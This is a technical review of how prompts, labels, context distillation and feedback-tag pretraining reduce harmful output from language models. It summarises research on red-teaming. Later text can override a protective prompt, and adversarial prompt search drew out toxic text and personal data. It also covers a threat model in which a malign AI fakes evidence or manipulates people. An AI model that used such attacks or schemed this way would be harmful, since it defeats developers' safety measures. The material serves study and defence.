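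### Good answers lost to hard and soft labels

The risk of a rare condition comes with a possible benefit, because the same factor of 1/P(G) also limits how much conditioning can raise the probability of excellent outputs. What matters to an optimizer is the ratio of harm to coverage. P(G) cancels out of this ratio:

P_G(harm)/P_G(excellent) = [P(harm)/P(excellent)] × [pass rate of harmful outputs / pass rate of excellent outputs].

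Suppose a quantilizer sets q to the share of the base's outputs that are excellent, which is 2% before conditioning. Its bound on harm is then the 1% base harm divided by 2%, or 50%. If excellent outputs pass the label 95% of the time, like other benign ones, conditioning lowers the bound to 5.3%. But if the label wrongly rejects most excellent outputs, perhaps because a good answer about cleaning products names a toxic gas, the bound can rise. If only 5% of excellent outputs pass, it reaches 100%, even though the label still rejects 5% of benign outputs overall and base harm still falls to 0.106%.

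If a hard label rejects every excellent output, their probability falls to zero. No quantilizer can then select one, and no reward can make KL-regularized reinforcement learning produce one, because the divergence would be infinite. A soft label that gives each excellent output a 5% chance of passing lowers their share from 2% to about 0.11%. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, an extra reward of 3β would be enough to restore their odds against outputs that always pass. But a flawed reward can just as easily restore harmful outputs that a soft label has made rarer.

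Vyas and colleagues offer a related choice between a hard and a smooth rule in their copyright algorithms. The hard rule discards an output just over the limit and keeps a nearly identical one just under it. Under the smooth rule, the chance of keeping an output falls gradually as it goes further over the limit. Russo's analysis also supports soft labels, but for a different reason. If scores run from 0 to 1, treating each score as the probability of success preserves the guarantee that the average score can't fall, while a hard cut-off at a high score loses it.

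### Why supervised fine-tuning has no cap

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the usual fine-tuning loss minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. The pretrained model is the starting point but doesn't appear in the loss, so nothing limits how much more likely an output can become. If the base model writes a particular reply once in a million attempts, the toxicity label could raise that rate to at most 1.06 in a million, and the expert label to at most one in a thousand. If half the fine-tuning demonstrations contained that reply, a model that fitted them well would write it half the time.

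This freedom lets good demonstrations teach excellent answers that the base would almost never write, which no common condition can do. But demonstrations can also teach a demonstrator's mistakes, including ones the base would almost never make, and they may leave old harms in place. If the demonstrations contain no harmful replies but 1% of the model's replies are still harmful, its loss is only about 0.01 higher per reply than if none were (in natural logarithms, like the other figures here). Training therefore does little to remove the last of the harm.

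Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show in *RL's Razor* that the choice of demonstrations affects how much earlier ability a network keeps after fine-tuning. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and accepted any even digit as the answer for an even one, so many different sets of labels were fully correct. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary correct set moved the network further from its starting distribution than reinforcement learning did, and made it lose more of its earlier ability to classify pictures of clothing. When they chose the correct labels closest to the original network's distribution, fine-tuning preserved more of that ability than reinforcement learning did.

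Of all distributions that are always correct, the base conditioned on being correct has the smallest KL divergence to the base. So the 1/P(G) cap can in principle apply to fine-tuning, if developers sample the demonstrations from the base model and keep only those labeled correct. Russo notes that filtering a model's own outputs this way is now a core part of many training pipelines. But a checkpoint trained on answers from people or from a different model has no such cap.

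### When a model does not compute the conditional

All of these results assume that a model with a prompt or tag produces the true conditional distribution. In practice, a trained model only approximates that distribution.

The rarer a tag is, the more harm an approximation error can allow. Suppose a model's average loss on tagged text exceeds the best possible by 0.0001 per text. If text with the good tag makes up a share P(G) of the total, the excess loss on that text could be as high as 0.0001/P(G). With the toxicity label, this would allow a harm rate of up to 0.16% instead of the ideal 0.106%. With a tag that appears on one text in a thousand, the same average error could allow a harm rate of about 10%, even if the rate under the true conditional distribution were 0.106%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for agents in which the possible shortfall in reward likewise grows in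 inverse proportion to the probability of the reward requested. These are worst cases, and a network may do better on a rare tag by applying what it learned from common ones.

P(G) is almost impossible to interpret when the condition is a prompt. Any particular introductory paragraph is extremely improbable as a piece of text, so 1/P(G) is too large for the cap to be useful. The prompt may still work like a common condition if the model responds to it as a sign of ordinary competence. But "the world's leading expert explains" might precede advertisements as often as expertise, and developers can't tell from the wording alone which association the model learned. They can estimate the cap for a tag by counting how often it appears in the training data, but for a prompt they have to sample from the model and measure the harm.

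## How much harm does a prompt remove from a raw pretrained model?

A good prompt can make a large raw pretrained model noticeably less toxic without further training. But the prompted model won't be safer than the safest kind of text it learned to continue, and anyone who can add more text can weaken the prompt's effect. Both limits make sense if the prompt is evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing.

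### Guessing the source of a document

To predict the next word of a web page, it helps to know whether the page is an encyclopedia entry, a product review or an angry forum thread. Nobody tells the model which it is, so it has to infer this from the words so far. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, that shapes how the text runs. The model can't be certain of the concept, so it averages over the possibilities. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes this average as a sum. If s is the hidden source of the text, then

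p(reply | prompt) = Σ p(reply | s, prompt)·p(s | prompt).

Each source's prediction counts in proportion to p(s | prompt), the probability that the prompt came from that source. By Bayes' rule, this probability is higher for sources that are common in the training text and for sources that tend to write text like the prompt.

Suppose that only two kinds of source answer the earlier question about mixed cleaning products. Careful sources wrote 10% of the answers in the training text, and one in 10,000 of their answers is dangerous. Careless sources wrote the other 90%, and one in 100 of theirs is dangerous. Developers then put an introduction before the question. A careful source is 1,000 times as likely as a careless one to write this introduction, so it multiplies the odds in favour of a careful source by 1,000, from 1:9 to 1,000:9.

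| Text before the reply | Weight on careful sources | Dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10% | 0.90% |
| Introduction that favours careful sources 1,000 to 1 | 99.1% | 0.019% |
| Introduction that favours careful sources 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 0.010% |
| First introduction, then user text that favours careless sources 1,000 to 1 | 10% | 0.90% |
| First introduction, then user text that favours careless sources 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

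The first introduction removes about 98% of the harm. A much stronger one removes only a little more, because careful sources still give a dangerous answer 0.01% of the time. As the last two rows show, adding more text can cancel or outweigh the introduction's effect.

This account also gives a more useful cap than 1/P(G), which is enormous when G is a particular paragraph. Suppose a prompt puts all the weight on a source that wrote a share w of the answers. The base distribution already gives that source weight w, so the prompt can make no reply more than 1/w times as likely, assuming it affects the reply only by identifying the source. Selecting the careful sources above multiplies any reply's probability by at most 10, however unusual the wording of the introduction. Selecting a source that wrote one answer in a thousand could multiply it by 1,000. Nobody knows w for a real prompt and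 model.

Xie and colleagues tried to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 considers "Polish" the most likely next word. This is slightly surprising because normal biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that a model will still infer the right concept given enough examples, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the odd transitions obscure.

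Their proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that a simple random process generates each document, and that the concept the prompt calls for is among those in the training text. When they trained small networks on artificial documents built this way, the networks learned from examples in the prompt and did better with more and longer examples. But larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain. So the mixture account is a helpful simplification that real models probably don't follow exactly.

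### Evidence instead of instructions

A raw pretrained model treats an instruction as part of a document to continue. "Never give dangerous advice" might be the start of a forum's rules, and the most likely continuation could be another rule or a thread in which people ignore it. To get a careful answer, developers have to write the beginning of a document in which a careful answer is likely to come next.

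*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a prompt can condition only on what a document looks like, not on facts about the world. In its example, GPT-3.5 continued a heading that promised a full solution to AI alignment by writing that there was no single solution. When the same heading was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organization, the model wrote an introduction claiming that the report presented a full solution. The paper acknowledges that this may not have been the model's best attempt at a solution. GPT-3.5 also had further training after pretraining, so the example illustrates the point but doesn't test it on a raw model.

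There may not be a prompt that produces the distribution developers want. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target probabilities for the next token and used an optimization algorithm to search for prompts that would produce them in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Targets that were neither very predictable nor very random were the hardest to match, even when the prompt could consist of arbitrary vectors instead of words. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so pretraining doesn't seem to be the cause.

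Wang and colleagues' result probably isn't a serious obstacle to finding a low-harm prompt. Most of the difficult targets were artificial, and they found it easier to match distributions that language models had produced. They didn't measure harm. However, their result means that developers can't assume some prompt will reproduce the optimal policy π* for a given reward.

### What a 2021 experiment measured

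*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares the same raw models with and without a prompt. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since the largest model had only 52 billion parameters and was trained on text collected before chatbots were common. Two of the researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers called it the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest and harmless".

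They then took 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic text openings from a public collection, had models of different sizes continue them, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic after both kinds of opening. The prompt significantly reduced toxicity after non-toxic openings. After toxic openings, it helped more as the models got larger, with the bigger reductions at around 12 billion parameters.

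The prompt also seemed to help with harms it never mentioned. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, and larger ones did better on about fifty test questions about harm. On the mixture account, this is plausibly because someone who has been polite and accurate in fourteen conversations is probably not the kind of person who helps with a crime. This broader effect is an advantage over a toxicity label, which may not cover harm that isn't rude. But the same inference can also bring in unwanted traits. The researchers worried that a model might imitate an honest-seeming assistant so closely that it implied it could book a flight.

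The prompt didn't reduce the larger models' abilities much. On two programming tests, small models did worse with it, perhaps because it confused them, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. On a test of predicting missing words, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size. These results suggest that a prompt can reduce harm without making good answers much rarer, but they are only indirect evidence about coverage, because a programming score doesn't measure how often a model gives an excellent answer to a question about toxic gas.

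This experiment doesn't show whether a prompted raw model is safer than a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, because it didn't include a checkpoint trained on human demonstrations. The researchers concede that fine-tuning on non-toxic text, or filtering a model's training data or outputs, can reduce automatic toxicity scores much more than their prompt did. The toxicity detector also had known biases, and an average toxicity score doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

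### How later text undoes a prompt

A model's output depends not only on the prompt but also on the text after it, including the user's message and the model's own reply so far. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's distribution into an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. It proves that for any nonzero α, however small, some text can make the whole model act like the ill-behaved component.

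The reason is the same as in the table above. Suppose each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies the odds in that component's favour by e^β on average. (This β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart and is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) The two components then have roughly equal weight after log(1/α)/β sentences. Because of the logarithm, making the ill-behaved component much rarer helps little. If α falls from one in a million to one in a billion, an attacker needs only 50% more text.

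A protective prompt at the start forces an attacker to write more text but doesn't make the attack impossible. Wolf and colleagues prove that the extra text required is at most roughly proportional to the length of the prompt. In conversation, a model's own refusals also help protect it, because each one is further evidence that the text comes from a well-behaved source. Sampling n replies and keeping the best-behaved one helps too, but it adds only log(n)/β sentences to the amount of text guaranteed to be enough for an attack. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 in their main experiment, so a thousand samples would add only about a third of a sentence.

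A test of the theory used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had already had safety training. After about three sentences typical of a badly behaved model, it began to behave badly too. Adding a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned another copy of Llama 2 to stand in for it. They tested only two traits, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, neither of which is close to giving dangerous instructions. The proof also assumes that the ill-behaved component stays bad whatever text comes before it, so it doesn't cover a component that becomes harmless when asked for something serious.

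Still, there is no reason to expect a raw model to resist better. Wolf and colleagues found that the raw version of Llama 2 also behaved badly under the same treatment, and they note that raw models need little provocation. However, their estimate of β was a fifth as large for the raw model as for the chat model, so each bad sentence shifted the raw model less. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would make each bad sentence stronger evidence.

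Developers should measure a prompted model's base harm on the kinds of text it will process in use. For example, an agent that reads websites can come across a page of abuse even when there is no attacker in the conversation. Feedback tags may have an advantage here if developers can keep them in a channel that ordinary text can't overwrite.

### Turning a prompt into a fine-tuned checkpoint

A long prompt uses up part of the text that a model can read at once and adds computation to every reply. *A General Language Assistant* introduced context distillation to avoid this. The researchers trained a copy of the model, without the prompt, to make the same predictions as the original with the prompt. If C is the prompt, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy, training minimizes

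KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where X is text drawn from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning a model on the prompt itself. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model given the prompt will predict 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it will predict more lists that start at 1. In experiments, context distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the HHH prompt, although the advantage shrank when both models were also given a short prompt afterwards.

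If the distillation were perfect, p_θ(X) would equal p₀(X|C) for every text X. The copy would then respond to any user message just as the original does with the prompt in front of it:

p_θ(reply | message) = p₀(reply | C, message).

The copy would therefore have the same base harm and coverage as the prompted model, and later text could undo its good behaviour just as easily. Moving the prompt into the parameters stops it from dropping out of a long conversation but doesn't make the prompt's evidence stronger.

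Real distillation comes close to this. The copies were about as toxic as the prompted models, at least for larger models. In about 6,000 comparisons among different models, people chose the reply that seemed more helpful and honest, and they preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time. But if the distillation corpus contains few dangerous requests, the copy could answer them very differently from the prompted model even when the average difference is small, as can also happen with a rare tag.

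Developers can combine prompting with fine-tuning by sampling demonstrations from a prompted raw model and fine-tuning an unprompted copy on them. The resulting supervised fine-tuned checkpoint approximates the prompted model's distribution. Like fine-tuning on demonstrations filtered from a model's own outputs, and unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this method caps how much more likely any reply can become. For example, if the prompt makes no reply more than ten times as likely as it was under the raw model, a checkpoint that perfectly copies the prompted distribution will stay within the same limit.

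### A prompt that writes the training data

Prompting and safety training can overlap, because a prompted model can generate the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production example, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters that uses about 23 billion of them for each token. To produce some of its safety training data, the company put its safety policy in a model's system prompt and sampled several answers to each request, along with their reasoning. Another model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model rewrote the remaining reasoning to sound like general deliberation instead of a recitation of the policy. The company then trained on these examples with the policy removed.

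This resembles context distillation, but the judging and rewriting steps change the result. The judge acts as a hard label of the kind discussed earlier, so it can remove harmful answers that the prompt alone would have allowed. It also checks for unnecessary refusals. The rewritten text is no longer a sample from the prompted model, so it is less closely tied to the original distribution. Any cap on how much more likely an output can become applies only before the rewriting.

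Some of Reflection AI's training examples begin with a conversation that has already gone wrong. The company trained the model only on the last turn, in which the model refuses to continue. In the mixture account, harmful text is evidence that more will follow. These examples teach the model that a good answer can follow bad text, which a fixed prompt at the start of the conversation may not be able to do.

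On the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. We can't tell how much of this came from the policy prompt, because the company also filtered the pretraining data, ran reinforcement learning and merged the safety model with a more capable one. The company reports that, compared with the safety model's fine-tuned checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the two models then reversed some of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance. Because the finished model was heavily trained, these results can't be used to estimate how a raw model would do with the same policy in its prompt.

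### When the likeliest author is an AI

With the HHH prompt, a raw model continues the words of an AI assistant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this dangerous, at least for much more capable models, because the AI being imitated may not be safe. The paper prefers having the model predict what people would write. But a request for very capable work can also lead the model to predict an AI author, and this becomes more likely as AI improves. The paper gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would probably have been human in 1990, but by 2022 would almost certainly have included a computer.

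Their worst case involves a malign AI that is capable enough to fake whatever text the prompt contains. Suppose the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance to such an AI already existing. If people would produce the requested work with probability one in 100, the model gives only about a 1% chance that the malign AI wrote it. If people would produce it with probability one in a million, that chance rises to about 99%. This can happen even if the training data contains nothing written by such an AI, as long as the model gives the possibility some probability and can predict what the AI would write.

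This argument depends on large models predicting text by reasoning about how the world might have produced it, which the authors consider plausible but can't demonstrate. A more ordinary version of the worry needs only the mixture account. As AI-written text becomes more common on the web, prompts for helpful answers will give more weight to earlier chatbots, along with whatever faults they had.

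The paper proposes several ways to make an AI author less likely. Developers could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even one in which a few researchers carry on working after a nuclear war. But a malign AI that already existed could fake the evidence for these stories too, so they can't reduce the probability of a malign AI author below the model's estimate of the probability that such an AI exists now. Training only on older text would lower that estimate, but would leave out everything written since. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict it. But they might miss some, and a malign AI could still manipulate people into writing what it wanted.

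Developers could also make a human author more believable by dividing a research problem into smaller parts and sampling each one separately. They couldn't safely feed one result into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is harder to attribute to people than research that took a year. The risk also adds up over many samples, as it does with repeated draws from a quantilizer. Developers could instead start by asking the model how best to prompt it, which is a smaller request than a full solution, but they would still need to know whose answer it was predicting.

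If an AI author is unavoidable, developers could try to make it benign by describing a world in which every laboratory has adopted a safe way of building AI. But they would need a good idea of which methods are safe, and if they had that, they might do better to use such a method directly. Alternatively, they could accept only outputs that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. The paper considers this unlikely to work, because few useful outputs can be checked this way and the checking software may have flaws.

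The simplest proposal is to ask the model for less ambitious work. Developers would try a series of prompts that call for increasingly unlikely work, measure the quality of the results and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. Its proponents accept that this limits what prompting can safely achieve, since no prompt can make a human author believable for work that no group of people could do.

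## How does pretraining with feedback tags work, and what did the first experiments find?

When developers condition a raw model with a prompt, they must guess what the model will infer from it. With a tag, they decide what it means in advance by labelling the training text. In the first experiments, tagging made a very small model's text about thirteen times less toxic, with little loss on most tests of ability. However, the researchers used the same detector to assign the tags and grade the results, and they didn't compare the tagged model with a checkpoint fine-tuned on demonstrations.

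### Labels for sources and rewards

CTRL (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) is a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained with control codes that mark where text came from. Each training sequence started with a code such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror", and the model learned to predict the text x given the code c, or p(x|c) instead of p(x). Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the horror code and a satisfied customer's comments after the reviews code. Adding a star rating to the reviews code produced a review with that rating. The model could also estimate which source was most likely to have produced a given text, an inference that a prompted raw model has to make without labels.

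A code that identifies a text's source gives little information about whether a particular passage is harmful. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) came closer to feedback tags by training GPT-2 further on documents that began with a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, labelled an agent's actions with the rewards that followed them. They wrote each recorded episode as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken, and trained a network to predict the actions. To use the network, they gave it a target reward, took the action it predicted, reduced the target by any reward received, and repeated. In a toy example, they trained it only on random walks through a graph, and it found the shortest paths when the target was the highest possible reward.

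On simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and plain imitation of the same data averaged 46.4. Results on Atari games were less even, with Decision Transformer scoring nearly twice as much as imitation on Breakout but slightly less on Qbert. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. On most tasks, the best of these percentages did about as well as conditioning on a high reward, which suggests that Decision Transformer had learned to pick out the good part of its data. But finding the best percentage requires trying several, and a network trained on a small share of the data learns nothing from the rest.

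### Tagging a document

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied this approach to language models through conditional training. Their segments were sentences in prose and lines in computer code. The tag cⁱ on each segment xⁱ was "good" if its reward R(xⁱ) was at least a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. The next-token objective was then to maximize

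log π_θ(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ),

which by the chain rule equals

Σ [log π_θ(cⁱ | everything before cⁱ) + log π_θ(xⁱ | cⁱ and everything before it)].

The part with xⁱ trains the model to write segments that match their tags, and the part with cⁱ trains it to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad. CTRL did not learn to make this prediction, because its code was always given.

The passage below and its toxicity scores are invented. The threshold is 0.00056, the value Korbak and colleagues list for their toxicity experiment. I take this to be the highest probability of toxicity a sentence can have and still count as good.

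| Tag | Sentence | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The bus to the lake leaves at nine. | 0.0004 |
| Bad | The driver is a complete moron. | 0.98 |
| Bad | Bring a towel, because the old changing rooms are filthy. | 0.002 |

The last sentence is harmless, but it isn't bland enough to get the good tag. The forum post *Pretraining language models with human preferences* explains that only about the safest 5% of sentences got that tag, so a bad tag meant only that a sentence wasn't among the very safest. This seems to describe the toxicity experiment. For personal data and code style, the threshold was zero, so a segment was tagged bad if it had even one detected problem.

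The threshold is so strict that few sentences count as "good". By the 1/P(G) cap, a harm the detector misses could be up to 20 times as likely in a sentence tagged "good" under perfect conditioning.

Most earlier work, including CTRL, labelled longer stretches of text. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging every segment worked substantially better. This is plausible, because one insult in a long document shouldn't teach the model that the polite sentences around it are bad. Scoring every sentence takes extra compute, but the scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained, and developers can reuse the tags in later training runs.

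### Sampling after the good tag

To generate text, Korbak and colleagues gave the model a marker for the start of a document, followed by the good tag. The model had learned to predict tags, so it could have produced a bad tag partway through and continued with text to match. They prevented this by setting the bad tag's probability to zero. In the experiments on toxicity and personal data, they also blocked further good tags. In the code experiment, they let the model produce a good tag before each new line and deleted the tags afterwards.

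They also left the tags off a random 1% of sentences during training. This slightly improved the model's match with text from GPT-3, which they used as a measure of general ability, with a negligible increase in harm. They suspected that GPT-3's text would otherwise be too unlike the training data because it contains no tags.

With both tags blocked, every generated sentence after the first lacks a tag. Nearly every sentence in the training data has one, so a perfect predictor would treat these later sentences as part of the untagged 1%, which is a random mixture of good and bad. It would therefore condition only its first sentence on the good tag, then write whatever usually follows such a sentence in the training data. This text would probably be mild, since documents tend to keep the same tone, but it could still drift towards abuse. The code experiment came closer to conditioning every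 line.

The bad tag creates a risk because the model tends to write toxic text after it, as the researchers said in the forum discussion. One suggestion there was to delete the tag from the model before releasing it. This would stop people from using the tag to prompt toxic text, but it wouldn't remove what the model had learned about such text.

### Other ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other uses of the scores. Filtering discards documents with low average scores and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training trains the model normally on acceptable segments but lowers the probability of each token in the others. Reward-weighted regression weights each segment by exp(R(xⁱ)/β). Advantage-weighted regression weights each token by how far the segment's score exceeds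 the model's estimate of that score.

In the toxicity experiment, filtering kept the best quarter of the documents, so the model trained on each one about four times. The main advantage of tags is that the model can train on four times as much different text with the same training budget.

Reward-weighted regression barely lowered toxicity, though it should appeal to anyone who accepts the Bayesian reading because its weights are those of the exponential tilt. The reason may be that toxic sentences kept too much weight. The reward ran from 0 for a harmless sentence to −1 for a certainly toxic one, and β was 1, so a certainly toxic sentence still counted e⁻¹, or 37%, as much as a harmless one. A smaller β would have lowered that share, but Korbak and colleagues tuned β for both low harm and closeness to GPT-3, so smaller values may have reduced the model's ability too much.

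### How much harm the tags removed

All the models used the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. That was roughly the best amount of data for models of that size, but such models were tiny even in 2023. The experiments on toxicity and personal data used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and those on code used 1.5 million Python files.

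A detector trained on online comments scored toxicity. Another tool counted names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details per character. For code, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python. Bad formatting isn't a safety problem, but a computer can check it exactly.

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. If the detector had scored every text as either 0 or 1, these averages would mean about 58 toxic texts and four or five, respectively. The thirteenfold reduction is therefore approximate, but it is far too large to be chance. The toxicity of the worst texts also fell by about a factor of ten. The averages were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

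Conditional training did best on toxicity and personal data, while filtering did slightly better on code style. Neither reward-weighted nor advantage-weighted regression reduced harm much in any of the experiments. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on personal data and code style.

The model didn't follow the tag perfectly. If every sentence had met the threshold, the average toxicity per sentence would have been below 0.00056, which is about half the measured figure. This comparison is rough because the detector scored whole samples instead of separate sentences, and only the first sentence came directly after a good tag, but it gives some idea of the gap between a trained model and the true conditional distribution.

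These figures are also limited evidence about base harm. The same detector assigned the tags and graded the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal harm that the detector misses or false alarms that had shaped the model's writing. Korbak and colleagues used sampling settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones. An optimizer that samples from the full distribution could find harmful text that these settings rule out.

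### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

Random samples don't show how a model behaves when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Korbak and colleagues therefore used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that elicit harmful replies. They started with a pool of prompts and measured the average harm score of 512 replies to each one. They picked four prompts, favouring those with the highest scores, and asked InstructGPT to write 20 more like them. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole search ten times for each model and task. The tagged model always received the good tag before the adversarial prompt.

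After ten rounds, average harm on toxicity and personal data was still up to ten times lower with conditional training than with standard pretraining. The most effective toxic prompt the paper prints scored 0.96 against the standard model and 0.16 against the tagged one. But harm was still rising in the last round, with no clear sign of levelling off. This fits the mixture account, in which text placed after a protective prompt can outweigh it. Putting the tag in a protected position keeps an attacker from changing it but doesn't stop the later text from counting as evidence.

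The tagged model has a weakness that the average over all prompts does not show. On personal data, the worst printed prompt scored 0.036 against the standard model, but a list of five email addresses scored 0.058 against the tagged model. No training segment with the good tag contained a detected email address, so this prompt contradicted the tag, and the model seems to have followed the prompt. For code style, the worst printed prompt also scored higher against the tagged model (0.71) than against the standard model (0.41), but this is weaker evidence because the score included the prompt itself, which was already badly formatted.

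Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data, so a method's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

### What the tags cost in ability and variety

Conditional training did slightly better than standard pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Korbak and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The table gives the average scores of the models trained to avoid toxicity and personal data.

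| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4 on GLUE, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training lost little or nothing. But GLUE doesn't require writing text, and the researchers replaced the part of the model that predicts tokens with one that chooses a label or a score. The results therefore show what the model had learned but provide almost no evidence about coverage.

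HumanEval, a set of programming problems, provides better evidence about coverage. One of its scores is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This measures something close to what a soft optimizer needs, because a scorer can pick out the correct program if the base distribution produces it at all. On HumanEval, the code model with feedback tags did worse than the standard one. Filtering, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression all equalled or beat conditional training, and only filtering caught up with standard pretraining at 100 attempts.

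Part of the loss may have come from how the researchers sampled. For HumanEval, they put a good tag before the problem and then blocked both tags, so the model had to write whole programs without the tags that nearly every line of its training data had. They didn't test this explanation. A preference for tidy lines may also have made some correct programs less likely.

The training methods also affected how varied the texts were. Conditional training reduced the entropy of the tokens across a set of samples, which means that the model spread its choices over fewer words, but it added little repetition within each text. Models trained with unlikelihood or either of the two weighted methods kept their variety of words but repeated themselves slightly more within each text. None of the models was reduced to producing a few stock phrases.

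A model that stops writing insults or names will inevitably lose some variety. A threshold that only 5% of sentences pass could also exclude whole subjects, such as crime or illness, because toxicity detectors rarely score sentences about them as completely safe. Entropy doesn't distinguish between these two losses, although losing whole subjects would make a base distribution much less useful.

Korbak and colleagues' broadest measure was the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, estimated from 4,096 GPT-3 texts. In this direction, the divergence rises when a model gives little probability to text that GPT-3 would write. Of the five methods that used feedback, conditional training had the best combination of low harm and low divergence on toxicity and code style. On personal data, reducing the divergence further would have meant accepting more harm. The measure is biased because GPT-3 had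 standard pretraining and writes some toxic text, so a model can score worse for avoiding text that developers want it to avoid.

### Tagging only the last part of training

Adding feedback to a finished model would take much less compute than pretraining a new one. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used feedback for the rest. Starting late was always worse, often by a lot. On personal data, the harm score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The gap was also large on toxicity.

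The paper gives three different lengths for the shortest run: 3.3 billion tokens in the results section, 300 million in the set-up and 330 million in the figure captions. The first is the entire training budget. A tenth of that budget (3.32 billion) is 332 million, so "3.3B" is almost certainly a slip for 0.33 billion. Korbak's thesis repeats the 3.3 billion figure. The paper also says that, on personal data, feedback throughout training is "two to three times more effective" than the shortest run, but the printed scores differ by a factor of only about 1.8.

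Adversarial prompts widened the difference. On personal data, ten rounds of searching for such prompts made the model trained with tags throughout only as harmful as a model given tags late in training was after one round.

The researchers offer a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that it is easier to learn good behaviour than to forget bad behaviour, but acknowledge that they don't have strong evidence for it. The models that started feedback late also received less of it in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. These models also had to adjust to the new tags. Harm and ability both got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after the tags appeared, which is nearly a third of the shortest run. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that the best starting point for a 1.7-billion-parameter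 model depended on how they sampled from it.

The late-starting models also differ from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoints that developers normally use. They trained on the same web text or code as before, with scores added, and saw no demonstrations of an assistant answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. Their feedback phase took up 50% or 10% of training, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% used for fine-tuning in the examples that Korbak and colleagues cite. But a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations might teach a model more about refusing than hundreds of millions of tokens of scored web text. The experiment therefore shows that early tags work better than late feedback of the same kind. It doesn't show whether they also beat a modern fine-tuned checkpoint.

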